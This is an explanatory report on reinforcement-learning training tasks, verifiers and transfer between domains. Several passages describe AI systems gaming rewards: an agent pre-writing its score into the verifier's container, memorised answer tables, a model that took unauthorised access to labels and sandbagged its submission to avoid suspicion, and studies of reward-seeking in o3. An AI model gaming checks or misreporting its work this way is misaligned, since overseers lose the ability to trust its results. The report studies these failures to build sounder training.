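A verifier takes little compute to run, but it can be easy to fool. Some of the factory's verifiers tested only a fixed sample of cases, and a table of 25 stored answers was enough to pass. The agent also had full control of the container where the verifier later ran, so it could write its own score in advance. The team added a test that replays memorised answers. It also restricted the agent's permissions, and later audits found no more exploits that relied on the old permissions.

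Proofs are harder to fit into this format. *K2-Horizon* describes a separate pipeline for the theory of machine learning, where papers often prove how quickly an error shrinks as data grows. The pipeline breaks a proof into its intermediate results and makes each one a question. A script checks the formulas and accepts any constant where the paper leaves it unspecified. For instance, if a paper shows that an error is at most some constant times √(d/n), 3√(d/n) would pass and (√d)/n would fail. The model gets the reward only if every part is right.

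This makes it harder to reach the final result by luck, but the checker still evaluates only the formulas, not the argument connecting them. The pipeline therefore includes an agent that tries to pass by guessing or by reusing information in the question. If it succeeds, the developers tighten or reject the task.

A whole machine-learning experiment can also become a task. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, describes how the developers pair a dataset with code that uses it and check that a small run works. They then remove a substantial piece of the code, such as the calculation of the error that training tries to reduce, and ask the model to rebuild it. In other tasks, the model gets a description of a published method but not the authors' full code.

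The model develops its solution on public data, and the verifier scores it on private data, so memorising the public answers doesn't help. The developers still choose the question, the data and the measure of success, so the model practises carrying out research more than deciding what to study.

### Rewarding progress beyond a baseline

Many research problems have no single correct answer. A scientist may want a faster algorithm or a material that conducts better, and any measurable improvement is useful. The K2 team built such tasks from papers with public code, starting with about 300,000 links between papers and code.

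Agents looked for papers with experiments that could run in 5–10 minutes on an ordinary processor. They rejected any that needed a GPU, a large download or substantial training. For each selected paper, another agent prepared a working baseline, a target, and a hint drawn from the paper's main idea. It made easy, medium and hard versions of the problem by changing how much help the model got and how much code it had to write.

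When a lower number is better, as with an error rate, the reward is

reward = (baseline − model's result) ÷ (baseline − target), limited to between 0 and 1

Suppose the baseline has an error of 0.40 and the target is 0.30. A model that reduces the error to 0.33 has closed 0.07 of the 0.10 gap, so its reward is 0.7. An error of 0.28 would give a reward of 1, the same as reaching the target exactly, and an error of 0.42 would give a reward of 0, the same as leaving the baseline unchanged.

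Because of the upper limit, training gives the model no reason to go beyond the target, even though research often aims to beat the best known result. A higher target would help, but ordinary progress would then earn less reward.

Measurements can also vary from run to run, for example because of random starting values. This variation affects the reward more when the target is closer to the baseline. In the example above, a random change of 0.005 in the error changes the reward by 0.05, but if the target were 0.39, it would change the reward by 0.5. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify these differences.

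The ten-minute limit restricts the computing needed for each check, but it also affects which ideas the model can practise on, favouring methods that work at once on small examples over those that work only with more data or computing. Each task also supplies the measure of success and a promising starting point, which can be the hardest things to find in real research.

The K2 team simulated a research community to cover some of what these tasks leave out. Ten agents with different specialities share a board of about 1,500 open problems and 870 improvement tasks. A problem closes when the first paper on it is accepted, so agents have to balance speed against care. A model acting as referee rejects papers that don't derive their answers, even if the answers are correct. Co-authors share 2.2 times the credit of a solo paper, which makes collaboration worthwhile. Before reinforcement learning,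 the team trained its models to imitate records of these simulations.

### Experiments in a simulated laboratory

In the tasks so far, the model is given most of the evidence it needs or can compute it. In a simulated laboratory, it must also choose which experiments to run. The simulator creates a hidden system, such as a faulty circuit or a chemical reaction, and the model investigates it on a limited budget before committing to an answer. The right answer is known because the simulator created the system.

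*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents 27 families of checkable problems with 178 difficulty levels. In one of the simplest, one of 32 samples is contaminated, and the model has five tests to find it. Each test can pool any number of samples and shows whether the contaminated one is among them. To be sure of finding it, the model has to halve the candidates with every test, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If it starts with a pool of eight and the result is negative, 24 candidates remain, but the four remaining tests can distinguish only 16.

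Lorup accepts a level only if it passes a check on 64 practice instances. A scripted solver that reasons correctly from the evidence must succeed at least 75% of the time. A plausible strategy that skips the reasoning may succeed at most 25% of the time, and each known shortcut at most 35%.

The same approach can show which scientific skill a problem requires. Lorup ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order and left only the analysis to the scripted solver. The solver still solved 98–100% of the problems about identifying a chemical mechanism, so the difficulty of these problems lies in interpreting the results. It solved only 2–28% of the problems about discovering a hidden rule, where the choice of experiments matters much more.

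Short problems quickly become too easy for stronger models. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 45 of the standard discovery problems it attempted and 71 of 84 harder ones, of which the scripted solver solved 79. In projects with eight or more linked stages, where the model sees only recent results and has to keep notes, it solved 8 of 14 and the scripted solver solved 13. On still longer projects, most of its failures involved facts it hadn't written down before they dropped out of view. Making projects longer may therefore keep these problems useful for longer than making a single question more complicated would.

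#### What training in simulated laboratories teaches

Lorup first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts, most of them the model's own. On new problems from the 12 families of discovery puzzles used in training, the model's success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8%. Part of that gain came from giving answers in a valid format. Lorup kept three other families out of training. Of all 15 families, there were five in which the model had never succeeded before this training, and it gained at most one success in each of them.

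The model also learned to skip some experiments. Some questions about cause and effect require an intervention, but a guess from existing observations is occasionally close enough to the right answer. Before training, the model relied on observations alone in 5 of 23 attempts at such questions, and afterwards in 19 of 24. Such guesses work in only 7–16% of cases, but that was close to the model's own success rate. Lorup recommends rewarding an answer only if the model ran the relevant experiment.

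A separate study applied reinforcement learning to two kinds of laboratory work outside the main suite. In a replication task, the model receives a claim about a treatment, the original data and a budget. It judges the claim, runs a simulated replication and then judges the claim again. The verifier checks its judgments and the analysis behind them. For example, if the original researchers treated whole cages of mice, the analysis must count cages, because counting each mouse separately would overstate the evidence. In a method-comparison task, the model decides whether a new way of measuring patient samples can replace an existing one.

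One training run used only replication tasks, and the other replaced a third of them with method-comparison tasks. The table shows each run's success on new tasks of both kinds.

| Model | Replication | Method comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.1% | 14.1% |
| Trained on replication only | 72.1% | 12.5% |
| Trained on both | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low effort, same token limits | 44.6% | 35.9% |

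Training on replication greatly improved replication but did not noticeably change method comparison. The method comparison score fell from 14.1% to 12.5%, which is well within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that replication training harmed that skill. Training on both tasks improved both. The mixed run finished lower on replication than the replication-only run, but the two were level three-quarters of the way through and Lorup ran each only once, so the final difference could be due to mixing the tasks or to ordinary variation.

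Each run included 3,072 simulated investigations. The replication-only run took 9.4 hours on one GPU, or about 11 seconds per investigation including the weight updates. That is fast enough for a developer to let a model design thousands of bad experiments.

The evidence that these skills transfer beyond the simulator is weaker. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the replication-trained model improved from 50.1% to 60.5%, but the gain came from finishing more answers within the limits. Accuracy stayed at about 64% on questions that both the old and new versions answered. On 38 workflows built from real cancer-research data, the final model scored 45.4%, compared with 44.7% before training. An earlier version from the same run had scored 58.6%, so the result is unstable, and the workflows all come from three experiments in one study. Lorup's employer, Openhagen, licenses the environments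 to other organisations, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

The simulator's main weakness is that it includes only what its author programmed. The model sees the complete scoring rule and a list of permitted actions, and the hidden system follows equations the author already knows. Real experiments can fail for reasons nobody anticipated. *K2-Horizon* describes agents that build simulators from technical documents. This could widen the range of subjects, but the simulators are still limited to what the documents and agents supply.

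### Physical experiments as the reward

The cheapest way to learn from physical experiments is to reuse results that laboratories have already recorded. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's predictions of what proteins do. The finished model scored 0.59 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for copying the known functions of similar proteins. This comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

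Checking an answer against recorded results is quick because someone has already done the experiment. But the records cover only what people have tested, and Tang and colleagues note that experiments have confirmed the functions of only a small fraction of proteins. A reward based solely on recorded functions would penalise correct predictions that nobody has tested yet.

New experiments would avoid that problem. A model might propose eight sets of conditions for a chemical reaction, and a laboratory would try them all and use the measured yields as scores. But reinforcement learning needs many results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 updates, 32 starting situations per update and eight proposals for each situation, which requires 25,600 results. A laboratory that could test 96 proposals a day would need about 267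 days to produce them.

More equipment would help only up to a point, because each update normally needs results from experiments that the current model proposed. Even with unlimited laboratory space, 100 updates would take at least 100 days if each experiment takes a day, and more than eight years if each takes a month. The developer could save time by training on older results, but those would come from an earlier version of the model.

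Physical measurements are also noisier than most computer checks. If a laboratory tests half of a group of proposals on Monday and the rest on Tuesday with a new batch of chemicals, GRPO may reinforce some proposals because of the chemicals used to test them. Testing the whole group together would reduce this error. Repeating each test four times would halve the random error in the average but quadruple the number of tests. Training on physical experiments would suit fast, repeatable ones much better than, say, clinical trials.

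A model can also work in a laboratory without any of this training. It can propose an experiment, read the result in its prompt and suggest a better one while its weights stay the same. A discovery made this way shows that the model is useful in a laboratory, but not that laboratory results trained it. Results train a model only if they change its weights, either during the experiments or later as part of a dataset.

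### Predicting the result instead of running the experiment

Another way to reduce the cost is to have a second model predict how an experiment would turn out and use the prediction as the reward. Lin and colleagues tried this on computer experiments in which a model proposes changes to how another language model is built or trained. One experiment with a 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 GPU-hours, so running all 25,600 experiments would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

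Their method runs only a small share of the experiments:

1. Run 100 experiments and record how much each proposal improved on a reference model.
2. Show these records to a language model, which predicts the gain from each new proposal. Its weights don't change.
3. Use the prediction as the reward, after limiting extreme values. Give low scores to proposals that are impossible to carry out or repeat earlier ones, and a small bonus to unusual approaches.
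4. Pause training from time to time, run some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and add the real results to the records.

Without step 4, training would increasingly reward proposals that the predictor scores too highly. When Lin and colleagues kept the records fixed, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. Adding real results largely preserved the predictor's ability to tell better proposals from worse ones.

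The researchers then ran the trained model's proposals on tasks outside the training set. These tests covered ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, and diffusion models, which generate text by gradually refining it. The gains measure how much better the resulting models predicted text, and the two columns use different units.

| Source of proposals | Ordinary models: average gain | Made the model worse | Diffusion models: average gain | Made the model worse |
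|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 27B model | −7.9 | 70% | −4.2 | 60% |
| Same model, shown 300 real results | 4.0 | 41% | 4.0 | 14% |
| GPT-6-sol, shown 300 real results | 6.2 | 30% | 4.9 | 0% |
| 27B model trained on predictions | 17.1 | 39% | 7.1 | 8% |

Training on predictions produced the largest average gains, and generating the data cost 33% less than the 300 real experiments shown to GPT-6-sol. But on ordinary language models, the trained model beat GPT-6-sol in only 52% of direct comparisons, and more of its proposals did harm. Its average gain was higher because its successes were larger, so it suits a researcher who can run several proposals and keep the best.

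A laboratory could in principle use the same method to run hundreds of physical experiments instead of tens of thousands, provided that the predictor had enough information about the subject. Step 4 tests the proposals that the predictor rates highly, so it can correct predictions that are too high. But the method would still miss good ideas that the predictor predicts will fail, because they get a low reward and no experiment. Many surprising discoveries would look likely to fail beforehand.

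## Can selecting hard problems select broken ones?

Selecting hard problems can select broken ones. A task can have a low pass rate because it is hard for the model or because its verifier rejects correct answers, and a filter that uses only pass rates can't separate the two cases. Selecting for harder tasks therefore also selects more broken ones.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 tasks and the model attempts each one four times. Fifty tasks have broken verifiers, so the model always scores 0 out of 4 on them. The other 950 are sound, but the model also scores 0 out of 4 on 95 of them. Broken tasks make up 5% of the pool but about 34% of the tasks that look hardest (50 of 145).

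If b is the share of broken tasks in the pool and z is the share of sound tasks that the model never solves, then

broken share of unsolved tasks = b ÷ (b + (1 − b)z)

The table keeps the 50 broken tasks and changes how many of the sound ones go unsolved.

| Sound tasks never solved | All unsolved tasks | Broken share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 2% | 69 | 72% |
| 0.5% | about 55 | 91% |

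As the model improves, it solves more of the sound tasks, so broken ones make up a growing share of those left unsolved. Making more attempts at each task has a similar effect. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a sound task on each attempt, it fails four attempts in a row 66% of the time, but it fails 64 in a row only about once in 850.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests how large the effect can be. It found flaws in 59% of the problems that were hard for o3 but only 16% of the whole benchmark, though the problems it didn't review may also have flaws.

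In GRPO, a task that always scores zero does harm mainly by wasting compute, and it wastes more when a developer gives unsolved tasks extra attempts. Another 64 attempts at each of the 145 tasks above would take 9,280 rollouts, including 3,200 on tasks that no answer can pass.

### Tasks that look ideal because the model can cheat

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, but its verifier has a gap that the model exploits in three attempts out of eight. The pass rate is 37.5%, inside the 30–70% range that worked best for Bae and colleagues. Each exploit gets an advantage of +1.29 and each honest failure gets −0.77, so training makes cheating more likely. The pass rate climbs until the developer retires the task as mastered, by which time the model has learned the exploit. A curriculum that favours pass rates near 50% would draw the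 task more often during this climb.

Partial credit doesn't solve this, because a model that cheats can deliberately get an imperfect score, which looks like honest progress on a hard task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model got unauthorised access to the correct labels, then deliberately made its solution worse before submitting it, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

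The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, even though models had become better at avoiding it over the previous year. One founder said making a grader that resistant takes many rounds of revision. A rule about pass rates can't replace that work, because exploiting the grader produces the pass rate the rule selects for.

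### Telling a hard task from a broken one

The usual check on a new task is to run its reference solution and see whether it passes. This misses any mistake that the solution and the verifier share. If both calculate kinetic energy as mv² instead of ½mv², for example, the reference solution passes and every correct answer fails. *K2-Horizon* reports that such shared errors were the leading cause of false 0/4 scores in the K2 team's task factory.

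In response, the team requires that the reference solution and the verifier share no code that derives the answer. It also runs a separate check that substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem, and trusts a score of 0/4 only after this check. The substitution check catches verifiers that reject correct work, whereas the factory's other gates, which involve submitting bad answers and looking for ways to cheat, mostly catch verifiers that accept too much.

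An agent also reads the failed attempts and sorts them by cause, such as a correct answer that the verifier rejected, an ambiguous instruction, a timeout or a faulty tool. Failures of the computing setup never count as difficulty. The wording is probably at fault if every attempt misreads the same clause, and the verifier may be at fault if every attempt gives the same "wrong" answer.

Agreement between attempts doesn't prove that a question is broken, though. On one materials-science task, all four attempts divided by 1,000 instead of multiplying when they converted a quantity from GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹. They were wrong by a factor of a million, but the task was sound. Such agreement is therefore a reason to check the reference answer rather than discard the question. Reflection also looks for this kind of agreement in its science questions.

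When the verifier has rejected a correct answer, the K2 team first clarifies the instruction and then makes the verifier more tolerant of format, for instance by ignoring the order of a list when order doesn't matter. The team doesn't relax the scientific requirement. It also learned that forbidding a method in the instruction has little effect unless the verifier checks for that method, because agents found ways around unenforced bans.

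For other kinds of task, the same team requires at least one success. It keeps a web-search question only if a strong model fails all eight attempts from memory and an agent with a search tool succeeds at least once in eight. The agent's success rate over its first four attempts must also stay below a ceiling, to exclude questions that are too easy. One success is good evidence that a question has a findable answer, but with only eight attempts, the rule also discards many sound questions that the agent rarely solves.

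### Checking the attempts that pass

Reading failed attempts won't reveal that a task can be gamed, because attempts that exploit it are scored as successes. The precautions in the *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore cover successes too. Before training, agents try to cheat the software tests. During training, a judge can reject changes that pass those tests, and Reflection removes tasks that later turn out to be faulty.

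The later checks matter because a stronger model can find an exploit in a task that was safe for a weaker one. Removing such a task is also safer than relying on the judge to catch every exploit. In the earlier group of three exploits and five honest failures, if the judge catches all three exploits, every score is zero and the group correctly produces no update. If it catches only two, the remaining exploit is the only success, and its advantage rises from +1.29 to +2.65. The group changes the model less overall, since the standard deviation falls from 0.48 to 0.33. But all the reinforcement now goes to the exploit the judge missed, so over many updates the model could learn to cheat in ways the judge doesn't catch.

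### The cost of discarding unsolved tasks

In the example pool, discarding every unsolved task removes all 50 broken tasks but also 95 sound ones. Those 95 are a tenth of the sound tasks, and the model has the most left to learn from them. The same rule would have discarded the hard problems that Qu and colleagues' model partly learned to solve after failing each one 128 times.

Auditing the unsolved tasks keeps more of them, and it is efficient because the broken tasks are concentrated there. Reviewing the 145 unsolved tasks would cover all 50 broken ones, whereas reviewing 145 tasks at random would cover about seven. If the audit catches 90% of the broken tasks and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, about 86 sound tasks and 5 broken ones would remain, which is about the same share of broken tasks as in the original pool.

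Keeping a sound task in training doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied a simple setting in which a key usually opens a chest, but the model sometimes has to switch to a hammer after the key fails. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the text the model first learned from, the model learned to make it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. When the switch was much rarer, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key, and the probability of using the hammer fell by a quarter to a half from an already low level.

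Something similar could happen with an unsolved task in a large pool. The task contributes nothing to training while other tasks keep strengthening behaviours that don't solve it, so the model may be less likely to solve it when the developer tries it again. This favours auditing unsolved tasks early and giving the sound ones hints or easier variants, instead of leaving them in the pool unchanged. An impossible task can never be solved legitimately, however long the run, so if it has an exploitable gap, it can reward only cheating.

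### Does the choice of tasks shape a model's motives?

Training reinforces everything in a successful rollout, including habits that the reward doesn't measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with GRPO on a simple table of actions. The reward depends on each action's hidden quality, and a separate trait is correlated with quality but doesn't affect the reward. The trait spreads when the correlation is positive and declines when it is negative. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change under selection, matched these changes exactly.

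Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a group pass, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1 and each failing one has −1. A habit that appears in three passing rollouts and one failing rollout gets a net push of (3 − 1) ÷ 8 = +0.25. If it appears in two of each, the push is zero. Groups with uniform scores also produce no push, so unrewarded habits can spread only through tasks with mixed results, which are the tasks a difficulty filter selects.

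One particularly concerning habit is thinking about the grader. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model guided by its developers' wishes would act the same way as a reward-seeking one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

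The researchers applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

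Across 14 coding tests about style, the model increasingly sided with the grader during the run, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The late version therefore wasn't simply more suggestible. The trend varied from test to test, and these versions aren't the o3 that OpenAI released.

The o3 results show the effect of more training rather than of different tasks, but Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Rewarding exploits thus seems to teach a model to adapt to the grader in general, as well as to use the particular exploits. But that training deliberately rewarded cheating, so the result doesn't show how much harm a few gameable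 tasks would do in a pool of a million.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on details of OpenAI's run. Either way, training on checkable tasks doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

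#### Why variety might not help

The standard way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to vary its training more. For example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level, and it learned to run right. Varying the coin's position would penalise that habit. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well in every new environment.

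Variety could even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

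An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. In each rollout, the model either reasons about the reward or uses a skill specific to that environment. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score. If a developer spreads the same compute over more environments, the model practices each specific skill less, but it can still practice reasoning about the reward in every environment, provided that what it learns in one carries over to the others. In simulations, even a very rare tendency to seek reward came to dominate once there were enough environments, though the rarer it was at the start, the more environments it took.

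The conclusion holds only if reward-seeking scores better on average from the start or improves faster, and transfers at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeking attempt at the same task, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. One reader objected that the model attaches no penalty to skills. Another pointed out that arithmetic and most of the reasoning skills developers want also generalise well without being reward-seeking. Variety may therefore favour good general habits as much as bad ones.

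A direct test would train copies of one model with equal compute, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and compare how strongly each copy's beliefs about its grader affect its behavior. It should also vary how many of the tasks are gameable. In the toy model, reward-seeking spreads more easily when it earns higher scores than honest work, and each gameable task adds to that advantage. Fixing those tasks wouldn't remove the advantage entirely, because working out what a grader checks can also help on a sound task, if only with the answer's format.

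## Do gains in one domain carry over to others?

Gains often carry over, but unevenly. In controlled experiments, small models improved at mathematics after reinforcement learning on almost any subject, but improved at logic puzzles mainly after training on the same puzzles. Some of this apparent transfer comes from a model learning to finish its answers and put them in the place the checker reads. In the much larger Beam run, the model kept its software skills through a long stretch without software tasks, and it improved at web research before any reinforcement learning on search.

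In 2025, Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not made similar gains in other domains. In their own experiments, gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other domains, whereas training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it forget general skills. Another 2025 study introduced Guru, a dataset that spans six domains, and found that models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains, but needed training on logic, simulation and questions about tables to improve at those.

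### Training on one domain at a time

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had been pre-trained but not trained further to answer questions. They used GRPO to train separate copies, each on 5,000 problems from one domain, and tested each copy on all four domains. The logic problems were all "knights and knaves" problems, in which the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. The puzzles came in 36 types. The table shows the gain in percentage points between the first and last training steps.

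| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves puzzles improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics helped far less with the puzzles. The logic score reached 98% after training on logic and no more than 33% after training on any other domain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen plenty of mathematics but few puzzles in pre-training, and that any reinforcement learning can bring out the mathematics. The Guru result fits this explanation, but neither finding proves it. A proper test would compare models whose pre-training differed only in how many puzzles it contained.

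The gains in the science column are weaker evidence of transfer than their size suggests. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, which means it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic, it still scored only 20–22%, so the gains may come from giving usable answers more often rather than from getting better at science.

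The mathematics scores also depend heavily on how the researchers measured them. The copy trained on mathematics finished at 66.3% on MATH500 in the training logs, but the paper's later tables give 82.8% for a model trained only on mathematics. That 16.5-point gap is nearly as large as the transfer effects in the first column.

### Better reasoning or better-formed answers?

Most comparisons change the prompts and the reward together. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately, using the same base model throughout. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions mostly about science and engineering, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer. Each run used 5,000 prompts.

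HumanEval, in the table below, tests short programs. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation, with another language model as the judge.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
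| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 scores barely depended on which training the model received. Chat training matched mathematics training to within a point, though only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics. The differences between the trained models could be noise, since two runs of the half-and-half version differed by two points. Direct practice may still help on harder problems, as the model trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 14.3% on the AIME competition, compared with 11.7% for the chat model.

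Conversational performance depended on both the prompts and the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems and 13 when they were web questions. Correct answers to a mathematics problem differ little in quality, so the reward model has less to distinguish between them. AlpacaEval adjusts for response length. The chat-trained model also did better under a second judge model, though that judge scored all the models lower.

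Yin and colleagues argue that the mathematics gains reflect better reasoning. When they sorted the MATH500 errors, wrongly formatted answers fell only from 1.8% to below 1%, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20–22%. But they counted responses stuck in repetition as reasoning errors, so part of the fall may come from the model learning to stop repeating itself.

The coding gains are more doubtful. The HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics problems, then rose to 81.1% by the fifth. The model is unlikely to have lost and relearned programming that quickly, and Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to response format. They also found that an untrained 8-billion-parameter model went from 9.8% to 43.1% on a similar coding test once the scorer repaired the line breaks and tabs in its output.

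Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is a useful check because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its HumanEval score from 54.9% to 56.7%, or about three more problems out of 164. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8% to 23.3%, compared with 35.1% after chat training with the reward model. The comparison with Qwen is confounded because Llama is also smaller and comes from a different family, but I still think much of the Qwen base model's broad improvement probably came from learning how to respond. There is stronger evidence that chat prompts and a reward model work better for conversation, since that advantage appeared in Llama and in both sizes of Qwen.

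### Transfer depends on the test

Games can also be used for training. For *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) built more than 360 text-based game tasks in which the model sees a grid of symbols and chooses moves. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks, another on 100 mathematics problems, and a third on 100 coding problems. They then tested all three on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems.

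| Trained on | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games beat training on mathematics by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, and there was only one run of each kind. The comparison also favours games because each game task can produce new situations, whereas each problem in a fixed set of 100 mathematics problems would appear about 32 times over 100 steps of 32 groups.

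The same game-trained model showed no clear change on other tests. Its score on recent mathematics competitions went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On SWE-bench Verified it fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on part of SWE-bench Pro it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%, with both changes within the margin of error. Results from Reasoning Gym alone would have suggested strong transfer, so the conclusion depends on which tests are run.

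The choice of test may also explain why mathematics training helped so little with logic in Yang and colleagues' study. Their logic test contained only one type of problem, which gives a large advantage to a model that has practised that type. Reasoning Gym covered 31 types, so general habits such as checking each step had more chances to help. Narrow tests can make transfer look weak even within a subject, as in the Openhagen Worlds experiment, where practice at replication did not change performance on method comparison.

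Larger models that already perform well have less to gain from learning the answer format. *ROSS* (AllSpark Team, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B separately on mathematics and code. Training on mathematics raised its average coding score from 39.7% to 41.2%, while training on code raised it to 42.1%. Training on code raised its mathematics score from 72.8% to 74.2%, while training on mathematics raised it to 75.2%. In both domains, training on the other domain produced more than half the gain of training on the domain itself. These differences are only a point or two, though, and would need repeated runs to confirm.

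### Order and forgetting

A developer who trains a model on several domains in turn may also lose earlier gains. Yang and colleagues found that the order of mathematics and science training made a large difference. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on mathematics cut its score to 25.4%, whereas a model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%.

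The pattern also held with a third domain. Across 12 sequences, final science scores were 36–39% when science came after mathematics and 26–32% when it came before. Mathematics also scored higher when it came first, at 80–84% compared with 77–80%. The science training used only multiple-choice questions, so later practice on mathematics may have disrupted the habit of choosing an option. A final science score close to the guessing rate would fit that explanation, but the experiments didn't test it.

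Besides causing forgetting, training on one domain can make another harder to learn. When the model was trained on science, then mathematics, then logic, it scored only 63.8% on logic, compared with 88.1% for a model trained on logic alone. Logic came last, so forgetting can't explain the gap, and the earlier stages must have made logic harder to learn.

Mixing the domains avoided most of these problems.

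| Domains | Worst order, average | Best order, average | Mixed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, logic | 56.3% | 70.0% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics, science, puzzles | 41.4% | 47.0% | 47.7% |

The best order still beat the mixture on mathematics in both sets, by about 3 to 4 points. But finding it meant trying all six orders, and the mixture's average was at least as good. Mixing looks like the better default for a developer with no strong reason to favour mathematics.

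Training on domains in sequence can help when one prepares the model for another. *K2-Horizon* reports that, for its small models, reinforcement learning on code worked better from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics than from the original model. With the 0.9-billion-parameter model, however, mathematics training on a late checkpoint made outputs too uniform and worsened performance, so training alternated between mathematics and code, with two stages of each. Mathematics performance began to improve again after the first coding stage.

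### What Beam's single-domain phases show

Reflection's Beam run included two long phases with a narrow range of tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming from 26% to 52% of the way through the run, then only on software engineering until 65%. Scores on software benchmarks held steady during the first phase, and scores on science and coding didn't fall during the second.

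The steady software scores are good evidence against serious forgetting in that run, because a large loss would have shown up in a before-and-after comparison. In Yang and colleagues' study, by contrast, a single stage of mathematics training cut the science score by about a third. But the steady scores also mean that the quarter of the run spent on mathematics, science and programming contests produced no clear improvement in software engineering.

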